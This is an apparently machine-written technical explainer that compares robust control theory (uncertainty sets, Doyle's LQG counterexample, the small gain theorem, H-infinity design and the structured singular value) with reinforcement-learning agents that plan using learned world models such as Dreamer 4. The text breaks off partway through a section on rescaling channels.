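# Robust control, model error and agents that plan with learned world models

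## What do a robust controller and an agent with a world model have in common?

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs feedback for systems whose mathematical models are inexact, and works out in advance how much harm the errors can do. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. Artificial intelligence researchers build world models so that a robot or a game-playing program can test actions in prediction before taking them. Both fields face the problem of choosing actions for a real system using a model that is known to be wrong somewhere.

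### Feedback around an imperfect model

*Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) describes an everyday example, the device that holds a car at a steady speed. The driver sets the speed, a sensor measures the car's actual speed, and a controller compares the two and adjusts the throttle. When the road starts to climb, the car slows, and the controller adds power in response to the drop in speed, without needing to measure the slope.

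Engineers call the car the plant, the real system the controller acts on. The speed reading is the measurement, and the slope is a disturbance, an outside influence the controller does not set. The arrangement is a loop because the throttle changes the speed and the measured speed changes the throttle.

To decide how strongly the throttle should respond, the designer needs a model of how the car gains speed, with figures for its mass, air resistance and engine. The single best guess is called the nominal model. No car matches it exactly, because passengers and luggage add weight and engines wear out. The difference between the real car (the plant) and the nominal model is the model error, written Δ. Feedback compensates for much of this error. A heavier car slows more on the hill, for example, so the controller opens the throttle further, even without a measurement of the mass. But if the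 engine reacts a little later than the model predicts, a controller that responds strongly can overshoot, correct back and overshoot again, making the car surge.

A robust design therefore has to work across an uncertainty set, which is a set of possible model errors or alternative models. For a car, the set might include every mass from a driver alone to five people and a full trunk. The designer considers the worst case in that set, without assigning probabilities. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, defends this on practical grounds, because the true distribution of what a machine will meet is often hard to know. For example, it may be easier to promise that a drone will not crash as long as peak gusts stay below 35 miles an hour than to say how likely each gust is. Tedrake also says that worst-case results are often pessimistic about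 how a system really performs and can lead to overly cautious designs. This is usually called conservatism, which means giving up performance or rejecting safe designs because the uncertainty set contains errors that cannot occur.

Robust control developed from the late 1970s in reaction to methods of the previous two decades, which computed the best controller for a given model without explicitly allowing for the model's errors. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, described the change as a revolution in thought that shifted the main concern of control research from optimality to robustness.

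### Eigenvalues, gain and a small error

Two quantities from linear algebra come up constantly in this subject, and people easily confuse them. Take an invented system whose condition at any moment consists of two numbers, each a deviation from its target, so that (0, 0) means all is well. At every step the following matrix turns the old pair into the new one:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

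The new first deviation is half the old first one plus ten times the old second one. The new second deviation is half the old second one.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks some vector without turning it. In a system that moves in steps like this one, every deviation eventually dies out if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. Here both equal 0.5, so the system is stable. But if it starts at (0, 1), it moves to (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125), and the first deviation takes ten steps from the start to fall to about 0.2. The eigenvalues alone are not enough to predict this temporary tenfold growth.

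Gain measures the excursion. It is the largest factor by which a system can amplify a signal, and for a matrix it equals the largest singular value. The vectors of length 1 form a circle, which the matrix maps to an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes. For this matrix they are about 10.02 and 0.025, so the gain is about 10.02. For signals that vary over time, engineers calculate the gain of the system's response at each frequency and take the largest value.

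Let *A* be the nominal model and let the plant be *A* + Δ. Suppose the zero in the lower left corner is really 0.025, a small error next to the 10 in the opposite corner. The eigenvalues move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1, and the system no longer settles. Any larger error in that corner makes the deviations grow without limit. Adding the same 0.025 to the upper right corner instead changes neither eigenvalue. An uncertainty set for this system is a collection of matrices Δ. It may limit only their gain, or it may also restrict which entries can contain errors, in which case the uncertainty is called structured.

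### An agent that learns its model

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually starts from a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, and training aims to find a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is called its effective horizon. With γ = 0.997, the horizon is about 333 steps, and a reward that far away is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

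An agent with a camera does not observe the state, though, because one frame of video leaves out whatever is behind the player or inside a closed box. A world model has to make up for this. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that most designs share. An encoder compresses the agent's observations into a latent state, which is a learned internal vector. In an early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the encoder turned images of 64 by 64 pixels into vectors of 32 numbers. A second learned component, the latent dynamics, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. Another component predicts the reward. Some designs add a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures, but the agent can do without it. Zidan and colleagues point out that the model only needs to reproduce the aspects of the world that matter for prediction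 and control.

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to cognitive science in the 1960s and control theory in the 1970s. Since then, neural networks have become able to learn the model directly from pixels.

An imagined rollout is a sequence of predicted states, actions and rewards generated without interacting with the real environment. The latent dynamics model starts each prediction from its previous one, so errors can build up along the sequence.

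An agent can use such a model to choose actions in two main ways. The first is model predictive control, which control engineers also use with hand-written models. The agent searches the model for a good sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, carries out only the first, takes a new measurement and searches again. PlaNet and PETS, two systems that Zidan and colleagues discuss, work like this. The second way is to train a policy beforehand on many imagined rollouts. The agent then acts by running the policy, with no search.

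A planner and a trained policy both use feedback, because each receives a new observation at every step. Model errors affect the planner each time it searches, while the trained policy retains whatever it learned from them during training. The planner also has to finish its search before it can act. *Dream-MPC* (2026) combines the two methods by adding model predictive control to an agent whose policy was already trained on imagined rollouts.

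### Dreamer 4

That agent belongs to the Dreamer line, the best-known family of systems that learn in imagination. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three parts of a Dreamer agent: a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor, which is the policy. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which real experience updates the world model and the world model generates the rollouts on which the actor and critic train. A rollout has to stop somewhere, so the rule given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an imagined state by mixing the rewards predicted along the rollout with the critic's estimates of what would come later.

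Dreamer 4 was the newest version of Dreamer that its inventor, Hafner, listed at the end of November 2026. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes training it to play Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), had learned to find diamonds by playing the game. Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training.

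From those recordings, the researchers trained an encoder with 400 million parameters and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion. They then trained a policy to imitate the human players and a reward model to recognise success at each task. Finally, they froze the world model and improved the policy on imagined rollouts that started from recorded moments. This training made actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic had estimated, and less likely otherwise.

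The agent then played the real game for the first time, in a thousand episodes of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recordings alone. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find one, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 uses the discount factor of 0.997 from the example above, so at the game's 20 steps a second it looks only about 17 seconds ahead. The researchers therefore led it to the diamond through a fixed series of smaller tasks.

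To test the quality of the world model, a person also played inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, against 5 in the best competing model. In the tested model, however, scenes stay consistent only over the 9.6 seconds its memory covers, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change into something else.

The training method includes several precautions against such faults. Half of the training mixture consisted of stretches of play in which a player completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues did not train the dynamics model on that half, because it might otherwise have predicted success too readily. They also slightly corrupted the past frames that the model works from, so that it would tolerate flaws in its own output, and penalised the policy for straying far from what the human players did. These precautions are sensible,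 but none provides a bound on the model's error.

### The same position, with one thing missing

Put side by side, the two vocabularies match fairly well.

| Robust control | Agent with a world model |
|---|---|
| Plant | The environment, such as a game or a robot and its surroundings |
| Nominal model | World model |
| Controller | Policy, or a planner that searches the model |
| Measurement | Observation, which the encoder turns into a latent state |
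| Disturbance | Chance in how the environment responds |
| Performance target | Discounted sum of rewards |
| Uncertainty set | No standard counterpart |

The designer of a cruise control and the makers of Dreamer 4 both know that their model is wrong, and both have to rely on it anyway. The likeness is closer when an agent trains only on recordings, because its policy has to be good before it first acts on the real system. Training also adds the hazard of model exploitation, in which the search for a high score settles on a policy because the model overestimates how well it will do. The consequences are minor in a video game, where the agent might lose a pickaxe. They could be more serious for robots that work among people, and Embo (2026), the robotics company that Hafner now heads, plans to have its robots practise motor skills in imagined scenarios before they do such work.

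The main difference is in the last row of the table. An engineer specifies the form of the error by hand. Mass appears in one known place in the equation for a car's motion, passengers can only add to it, and the engineer can look up the slope of the steepest road the car will meet. The engineer uses these facts to build an uncertainty set that covers cars nobody has weighed. Dreamer 4 has no such equation. An inventory item that turns into another item is a model error, but nobody knows how to write that error as a term with a specific place in an equation and a range of values.

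The agent's designers instead have data. They can compare the model's predictions with recordings held back from training, which shows how large the errors are in situations like the recorded ones but tells them little about other situations. When Hafner and colleagues trained a model without any video of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, its predictions from starting points there were poor, however much video of ordinary landscape they had trained it on.

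Engineers also fit models to measurements, and some learning agents estimate their own errors, so the contrast is not absolute. PETS, for example, trains several models and uses them together to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. But those estimates come from the same data as the models.

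## How does a bound on model error become a guarantee?

Before robust control, the standard way to compute the best controller for a linear model was the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimizes a weighted sum of the squares of the deviations and of the control effort. If sensors measure every state variable, the best controller multiplies each variable by a fixed number and adds the results. Although its design ignores model error, the regulator tolerates a good deal of it. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives the guarantee, which requires positive weights on deviations and effort. The loop stays stable when the plant responds to commands only half as strongly as the model predicts, or more strongly by any factor. It also remains stable with an unexpected lag of 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

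Few machines have a sensor for every variable, though, so engineers usually estimate the variables with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects the copy whenever its predicted measurement differs from the real one. Feeding the estimates to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal for a linear model with Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this controller has no guaranteed margin for model error.

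### Doyle's counterexample

The example has two state variables, one command *u* and one measurement *y*. A dot marks a rate of change:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

The noise *w* acts on both variables, *v* is measurement noise, and *m* is the strength of the command's effect. The model sets *m* = 1, but *m* may differ in the real plant. Without control, both variables grow. The penalty is *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², so a large *q* penalizes deviations more heavily than effort.

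Suppose first that sensors measure both variables. The optimal command is then *u* = −*f*(*x*₁ + *x*₂), with *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). Substituting it into the equations gives a system with this matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -mf & 1-mf \end{pmatrix}$$

A two-variable system of this kind is stable when the diagonal entries of its matrix have a negative sum and the determinant is positive. The determinant is always 1 and the sum is 2 − *mf*, so the loop is stable for every *m* above 2/*f*. Since *f* is at least 4, 2/*f* is at most one half, and the loop is stable for any *m* above one half, which agrees with the general guarantee.

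Now remove the sensor for *x*₂ and add the estimator. It corrects both of its estimates by *d* times the prediction error, where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) and σ is the assumed intensity of the noise *w*. The loop has four variables, two real and two estimated, and it can be stable only if

$$1 + (1-m)\,df > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

With *q* = σ = 1, both *d* and *f* are about 4.24, so the loop becomes unstable once the plant responds about 5.6% more strongly than the model predicts, or about 8% less strongly. No choice of *q* and σ can raise the upper tolerance above 6.25%, because *df* cannot fall below 16. Larger values of *q* and σ reduce that tolerance, to about 0.01% at *q* = σ = 10,000.

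The trouble arises because the estimator contains a copy of the model in which *m* is exactly 1. If the plant responds more strongly than this, the copy mispredicts the effect of every command, and the regulator acts on the mistaken estimate.

Engineers found a partial repair called loop transfer recovery, which designs the estimator for fictitious noise. In this example, the fictitious noise has to enter only where the command enters, instead of pushing on both variables. With an assumed noise intensity of 10¹², the loop tolerates gains from 0.47 to 167, but the estimator is no longer optimal for the real noise.

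### Learning the controller does not remove the fragility

A controller trained by trial and error can have the same problem, even though it contains no explicit copy of the model. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on Doyle's example, with *q* = σ = 1,000 and a command every tenth of a second. Their policy had four adjustable numbers and received only the noisy measurement. They started from 30,000 random settings and adjusted each in 100 small steps toward higher reward. The best policy scored 8.3% worse than the LQG optimum and was nearly as fragile.

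| Controller | Lowest stable gain *m* | Highest stable gain *m* |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both variables measured, *q* = 1 | 0.47 | No limit |
| LQG, *q* = σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.056 |
| LQG in Venkataraman and Seiler | 0.9802 | 1.0007 |
| Learned policy in Venkataraman and Seiler | 0.9633 | 1.0109 |

Lack of data cannot explain this result, because the researchers calculated each policy's expected reward exactly, which is equivalent to estimating it from unlimited simulated runs. They did this only for a plant with *m* = 1, so a policy earned no extra reward for also working at *m* = 1.02.

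They then multiplied the commands during training by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −*b* and *b*, and tried values of *b* up to 0.4. As *b* increased, the trained policies tolerated larger errors but had a higher cost on the unperturbed plant. A second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, showed the same trade-off.

In Doyle's example, adding more process noise during training shrinks the margins further, so it does not do the same job. The noise enters the loop independently of the controller's commands, but an error in *m* multiplies those commands, so its effects return through the measurement and cause new commands.

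Robotics researchers now use a broader version of this training, domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's masses, friction, delays and other properties. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that randomisation minimises the average cost over the possible plants instead of the worst-case cost. This usually produces less cautious controllers that are stable with high probability rather than with certainty. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that randomisation helps only with real systems within or near the range used in training, and that too wide a range can reduce precision.

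Fragile plants are also hard to learn. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied a variant of Doyle's example in which the command strength must be learned from recordings. They derived a lower limit on the extra LQG cost of any method that turns recordings into a stabilising linear controller. When the measurement noise and the penalty on effort both shrink by a factor of 100, keeping that limit at a given level takes about 1,000 times as much data. The limit still applies when the policy is given a longer history of observations, a common practice in reinforcement learning.

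### Pulling the error out of the loop

To get a guarantee, the designer first needs an uncertainty set, which robust control usually describes frequency by frequency. If a stable linear system receives a steady sine wave, it eventually produces a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and shifted in time. One complex number represents both changes. Its size gives the amplification, and its angle gives the shift. The system's transfer function gives this number for every frequency.

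Let *P* be the transfer function of the nominal model and *C* that of the controller. Write the real plant as

$$\tilde P = (1 + \Delta)\,P$$

This is called multiplicative error, because Δ is the error as a fraction of the model's response. If Δ = 0.1 at some frequency, the plant responds 10% more strongly than the model there. A complex Δ also shifts the timing of the response.

Next, separate the unknown part from the known part. The command *u* enters the block Δ, which produces an extra signal *e* = Δ*u*. The plant's output is therefore *P*(*u* + *e*). The controller feeds this back with a minus sign, so *u* = −*PC*(*u* + *e*), and solving for *u* gives

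$$u = -T e, \qquad T = \frac{PC}{1+PC}$$

*T*, the complementary sensitivity, also describes how closely the nominal plant follows a moving target. The loop now consists of an error block that turns *u* into *e* and a known part that turns *e* back into *u*.

By the small gain theorem, a loop made of such a pair is stable if both parts are stable by themselves and the product of their gains is below 1. Suppose *T* has a gain of 2 and Δ a gain of 0.4. A signal shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size on each trip around the loop, so a disturbance of size 1 adds up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The sum stays finite however Δ changes the signal's timing.

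In general, if *T* peaks at some value, the loop tolerates every stable relative error smaller than one divided by that peak. This rule accounts for the earlier results. For an LQR controller with full measurement, *T* never exceeds 2, so the loop tolerates all stable relative errors below 50%. In Doyle's example with *q* = σ = 1, *T* has size *df*, or about 17.9, for constant signals, so an error of 1/17.9, or 5.6%, is enough to destabilise the loop.

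### Why the theorem is exact

The small gain theorem gives a safety test that rejects no sound designs, as long as Δ can be any stable system of the stated size. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) proves this by constructing an error that destabilizes a design that fails the test. Suppose that the known part of the loop, here −*T*, amplifies signals at some frequency by more than the bound allows. Let Δ equal one divided by that part's complex response at the same frequency. A sine wave at that frequency then returns around the loop with its original size and timing, so it continues forever. A plain gain followed by a delay can produce this Δ and is small enough to belong to the allowed set.

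The theorem also holds with several commands and measurements, where the response at each frequency is a matrix. LibreTexts builds the destabilising error from that matrix's singular vectors. The error takes the system's response to the input it amplifies most and feeds it back in that input's direction, divided by the gain.

Checking steady sine waves is enough to settle stability for every kind of signal. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) explains why with the zero exclusion principle. If the nominal plant is gradually changed into the real one, the loop starts out stable and can become unstable only by passing through a point where some oscillation neither grows nor decays. If no error in the set can sustain an oscillation at any frequency, the loop never reaches that point and stays stable.

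For a concrete case, take an invented motorised arm whose position *y* should follow a target *r*:

$$\ddot y = -0.518\,\dot y + k\,(r - y)$$

The first term on the right is friction, and the model has *k* = 1. The arm behaves like a mass on a spring and resonates at about 0.93 radians per second, or one swing every 6.8 seconds. At that frequency it moves twice as far as the target, so *T* peaks at 2 and the theorem covers relative errors below 50%.

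The error that destabilises the arm has a size of exactly 50% at that frequency. It makes the arm respond about 1% more weakly than the model predicts and about 0.55 seconds late, so it would barely show on a graph of the motor's strength. A pure delay of about 0.54 seconds also makes the arm swing without settling. An error in *k* alone never destabilises the arm as long as *k* remains positive, because the arm then behaves like a stiffer or softer spring with friction. The theorem's 50% limit is exact when the error may include any delay, but far too strict for an engineer who knows that only *k* is uncertain.

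### Letting the bound vary with frequency

Models usually predict slow movements better than fast ones. A delay of up to 0.1 seconds, for example, causes a relative error of up to 10% at 1 radian per second, 96% at 10, and 200% at 31, where the response arrives half a cycle late and has the wrong sign. A single bound for all frequencies would have to be 200%, which would let an engineer guarantee almost nothing.

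The remedy is a weight, a known function of frequency that sets the size of the allowed error:

$$\tilde P = (1 + \Delta W_2)\,P, \qquad \text{gain of } \Delta \text{ below } 1$$

According to Wu's *Robust Control*, the weight at each frequency must be at least as large as the relative difference between the nominal model and any plant the engineer wants to cover. The engineer can measure the plant's response several times at a range of frequencies and choose a smooth curve that lies above all the differences. For the delay, the function 0.21*s*/(0.1*s* + 1) works, where *s* is *j* times the frequency and *j* is the square root of −1. It allows a relative difference of 21% at 1 radian per second, about twice what the delay can cause there, so the convenient set of plants is larger than the true one.

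The loop around Δ now contains *W*₂*T*, so the test for robust stability becomes |*W*₂*T*| ≤ 1 at every frequency. *T* can therefore be large at frequencies where the model is accurate, but must be small where it is inaccurate.

NASA compares two controllers for the same simple plant. The allowed error is 10% for slow signals, reaches 100% at about 20 radians per second and continues to rise. The first controller responds to signals up to about 6 radians per second. Its |*W*₂*T*| peaks at 0.3, so the loop would remain stable even if the errors were up to 3.3 times as large as assumed. The second controller responds to signals up to about 30 radians per second. Its |*W*₂*T*| peaks at 1.4, and the construction in the proof produces an error 70% as large as allowed that makes the loop oscillate at 199 radians per second, or 32 cycles per second.

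Both controllers would have passed a traditional check of phase margin, which is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable if nothing else changes. The first has a phase margin of 91 degrees and the second 76, both above the 60 degrees that LQR guarantees. But phase margin measures only tolerance to timing errors, and doesn't account for how large the model error is likely to be at high frequencies. The fast controller would be a good choice with a better model.

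### From stability to performance

A loop can stay stable and still do its job badly. The measure of performance is usually the sensitivity,

$$S = \frac{1}{1+PC}$$

which gives the fraction of a disturbance at the output that remains after feedback. If *S* = 0.1 at some frequency, the controller removes 90% of it. The designer states the requirement with a second weight, *W*₁, and asks that |*W*₁*S*| stay below 1. Setting *W*₁ = 10 for slow signals, for instance, requires the loop to reduce slow disturbances at least tenfold.

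Wu separates meeting such a target for the nominal model (nominal performance) from meeting it for every plant in the set (robust performance). To get from the first to the second, put the real plant into the formula for *S*. The sensitivity becomes *S*/(1 + Δ*W*₂*T*). The worst Δ makes the denominator as small as it can be, which is 1 − |*W*₂*T*|, so the requirement is

$$\frac{|W_1 S|}{1 - |W_2 T|} < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad |W_1 S| + |W_2 T| < 1 \text{ at every frequency}$$

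For a slow signal with *W*₁ = 10, an allowed model error of 20%, *S* = 0.05 and *T* = 0.95, the sum is 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69. This is below 1, so the design passes at this frequency. In the worst case, 6.2% of the disturbance remains instead of the nominal 5%, which is still within the 10% limit.

*S* and *T* always add up to 1, whatever the controller, so they cannot both be small at the same frequency. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are both 1 or more at some frequency, the sum in the test is at least |*S*| + |*T*|, which is at least 1, and the test fails. So at frequencies where the model may be off by 100% or more, no controller is guaranteed to reduce disturbances. A fast plant with a poor model of its fast behaviour therefore has to be controlled slowly, however good the computer or the algorithm.

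For a single loop, keeping |*W*₁*S*| and |*W*₂*T*| each below one half guarantees robust performance, because their sum then stays below 1. This does not hold in general for systems with several interacting loops, where the exact test uses the structured singular value.

### What H-infinity design minimises

The tests so far judge a controller that someone has already designed. H-infinity design searches for one. It takes the model and the weights, and looks for the stabilising controller with the smallest peak gain from the outside signals to the weighted errors. For a single loop, a common version minimises the highest value that this expression reaches at any frequency:

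$$\sqrt{|W_1 S|^2 + |W_2 T|^2}$$

This quantity is always close to the sum in the robust performance test and is easier to minimise. If the minimum is below about 0.71, the sum is below 1 and the controller has robust performance. If the minimum is above 1, no linear controller meets the target for this error set, and the designer has to lower the target or get a better model. Between those values, the designer has to check the sum itself.

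The LQG cost adds up squared responses over all frequencies, so a tall, narrow peak may add little to it. H-infinity design instead minimizes the peak of the weighted response. The tolerated model error is one divided by that peak, so lowering the peak lets the loop tolerate more error.

H-infinity controllers can still be fragile if the weights are wrong, because their robustness comes from including the model error in the design problem. An engineer who leaves out *W*₂ and minimises only |*W*₁*S*| optimises performance on the nominal model alone, and may get a controller that works on few other models.

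### The condition on the real plant

Everything proved above depends on the real plant belonging to the set. MIT lists this as a condition of the zero exclusion principle. At every frequency, some error in the set must turn the nominal response into the true one. The model must also have the same number of unstable modes (patterns of motion that grow unless controlled) as the real plant. A bounded relative error does not cover a missing unstable mode.

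An engineer who allows for delays of up to 0.3 seconds can prove that the motorised arm remains stable for all of them. If a slow network connection raises the delay to 0.6 seconds, the arm swings out of control. The proof is still correct, but it covers only delays of up to 0.3 seconds.

The theory does not supply the bound on model error. Repeated measurements show how much the plant varied during the tests, but the engineer has to judge how much it might vary in other weather or after ten years of wear. The theory also assumes that the plant is linear, while real motors have limits on their force and real joints stick. NASA therefore suggests trying the destabilising error from the proof in a detailed nonlinear simulation to see whether the failure predicted by the linear theory looks plausible.

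An engineer who doubts the bound can enlarge *W*₂, but *T* must then be smaller. Because *S* and *T* add up to 1, the controller has to leave more of each disturbance uncorrected.

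## Why is a bound on the size of the error alone too cautious?

The motorised arm stays stable for every positive value of *k*, but the small gain theorem guarantees stability only for relative errors up to 50%. This is because a bound on the size of the error also allows delays. In a machine with several commands and measurements, it also allows errors that mix the channels. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, mentions an espresso machine with one controller for water temperature and another for water pressure. Suppose the heater may be 10% weaker than its model and the pump 10% stronger. If the engineer states only the overall size of the error, the uncertainty set also contains machines in which the heater's command partly drives the pump. The controller then has to tolerate this fault, even though the wiring may make it impossible.

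A bound on the size of the error alone treats the error as unstructured uncertainty. Doyle (1982), in *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties*, considered a system with separate errors at its inputs and outputs. Lumping them into one matrix of a given size may give an arbitrarily pessimistic answer. Checking them one at a time can be just as misleading in the other direction, because two errors that are harmless separately may destabilise the system together. Doyle wanted a test that allows all the errors at once but keeps each one where it occurs in the system.

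### Errors in separate blocks

The method again starts by pulling the unknown parts out of the loop, this time with a separate block for each. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, use a mass on a spring with a damper. The mass, the damping and the stiffness are each known to within some percentage, so the model contains three unknown numbers, δ*ₘ*, δ*c* and δ*ₖ*, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Everything known goes into one system, *M*, and the unknown numbers go into

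$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_m & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \delta_k \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros represent what the engineer knows about the structure, for instance that a signal entering the stiffness error cannot come out of the damping error.

In general, Δ is block-diagonal, with square blocks along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A block can be a full matrix, a single number, or one number repeated several times when the same physical quantity appears in several places in the equations. Packard and Doyle point out that connecting several components and collecting their errors always gives a block-diagonal Δ for the whole machine, even if the engineer knows only the size of the error in each component.

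The structured singular value, written μ, measures how sensitive the known part is to errors of a given form:

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\text{size of the smallest allowed } \Delta \text{ for which } \det(I - M\Delta) = 0}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the size of Δ is its largest singular value. If no allowed Δ makes the determinant zero, μ is 0. Doyle introduced the function in 1982. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982) presented it under its present name in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*.

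The determinant is zero exactly when some nonzero signal *w* can sustain itself, because the known part turns *w* into *z* = *Mw* and the errors turn *z* back into *w*. When the signals change over time, *M* is the known part's response at one frequency, and the engineer calculates μ at every frequency. If the loop is stable without errors, it stays stable for every allowed error smaller than one divided by the peak of μ.

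A structured analysis can also show that a control loop is less robust than its phase margin suggests. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) compares two controllers for a plant that vibrates at 13 radians per second with very little damping. Both the frequency and the damping may be off by 20%. The first controller responds less to faster signals, and its loop tolerates errors of about 63% in the two parameters. The second contains a notch filter, which suppresses signals close to the expected vibration frequency and so handles errors in that frequency badly. Its loop can become unstable when the parameters are only 3.7% off, even though its phase margin is 65 degrees, compared with 55 for the first loop.

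### A two-channel example

The effect of structure is easiest to see in a matrix small enough to work out by hand. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ 0.01 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The known part amplifies a signal a hundredfold from the second channel to the first and shrinks it a hundredfold on the way back. Its largest singular value is 100.

If Δ can be any matrix, an error of size 0.01 is enough to destabilise the loop. One such error has 0.01 in the lower left corner of Δ and zeros elsewhere. The large gain turns a signal of size 1 in the second channel into one of size 100 in the first, and the error feeds it back to the second channel at size 1, so the signal returns without passing through the small gain.

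Now suppose that each channel has its own error and neither leaks into the other. Then

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(I - M\Delta) = 1 - \delta_1 \delta_2$$

A signal can return to its starting point only by passing through both entries of *M* and both errors. The factors 100 and 0.01 cancel, leaving the product of the errors. The loop can become unstable only if this product reaches 1, so at least one error must have a size of 1 or more. When both errors equal 1, the determinant is zero. Therefore μ = 1, and the loop tolerates errors a hundred times larger than the singular value bound allows.

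If we tested one channel at a time, the loop would appear to tolerate an unlimited error. When δ₂ = 0, the determinant equals 1 for every value of δ₁, and the same holds with the channels swapped.

### Between the eigenvalues and the singular values

The structured singular value always lies between two familiar quantities:

$$\rho(M) \le \mu(M) \le \bar\sigma(M)$$

The spectral radius ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue, and σ̄ is the largest singular value. Each end of the range corresponds to an extreme assumption about the errors.

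The value of μ is lowest when the error is the same factor δ in every channel, so Δ = δ*I*. The determinant of *I* − δ*M* is then zero when δ is one divided by an eigenvalue of *M*. The eigenvalue largest in magnitude gives the smallest such δ, so μ equals the spectral radius of *M*. The value of μ is highest when Δ may be any matrix. It then equals the largest singular value of *M*, as in the small gain theorem.

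Every block-diagonal structure includes the errors that affect all channels equally and lies within the set of all matrices. Adding errors to a set can't make the smallest destabilising error larger, so it can't lower μ. The value of μ for any such structure therefore lies between its values for those two sets. The lower bound, the spectral radius, assumes that errors can be complex. If they are real, as errors in a mass are, μ may fall below the spectral radius, but the upper bound still holds.

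In the example above, μ equals the spectral radius, since the eigenvalues of *M* are 1 and −1. A slightly different matrix separates all three quantities:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100 \\ -0.01 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of *N* are 0, and its largest singular value is about 100. With a separate error in each channel, the determinant of *I* − *N*Δ is 1 − δ₁ + δ₂. Equal errors cancel and never make the loop unstable, but errors with opposite signs add up. An error of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in the other is enough to make the loop unstable, so μ = 2.

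| Errors allowed | Smallest destabilising error for *M* | Smallest destabilising error for *N* |
|---|---|---|
| In one channel only | None | 1 |
| The same factor in both channels | 1 | None |
| A separate factor in each channel | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any matrix | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A bound on size alone cannot tell these two loops apart.

Recht gives an example in which both eigenvalues are ½ and the largest singular value is about 250. Replacing the 10 with 250 in the earlier matrix *A* gives the same values. If the error is the same factor in every channel, the loop tolerates errors up to a size of 2. If the error can be any matrix, the limit is 0.004, which is 500 times smaller.

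The same gap appears in a loop that changes over time. NASA considers a plant with two commands and two outputs. Each output accumulates its own command, and the first output also responds to the second command, ten times as strongly as to its own. The controller feeds each measurement back with a minus sign. Multiplying the two commands by any positive factors, equal or different, leaves the loop stable, but a matrix error of size 0.196 can destabilise it.

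Suppose that a fifth of the first command leaks into the second input with its sign reversed. The plant amplifies the leak tenfold on its way to the first output, so the first command pushes that output in the wrong direction. The loop then oscillates at 1 radian per second without settling. NASA leaves it to the engineer to judge whether such a leak is physically possible. It may be if two actuators share a mounting or a power supply, and in that case the low tolerance reflects a real risk.

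### Rescaling the channels

To calculate μ from its definition, an engineer would have to search through all the allowed errors, which is impractical for large systems. Engineers therefore usually rely on an upper bound, which they obtain by changing the units of the signals.

Return to *M* and multiply all signals in the second channel by 100, as if the pressure in the espresso machine were in hundredths of a bar instead of bars. In matrix form, this replaces *M* with *DMD*⁻¹:

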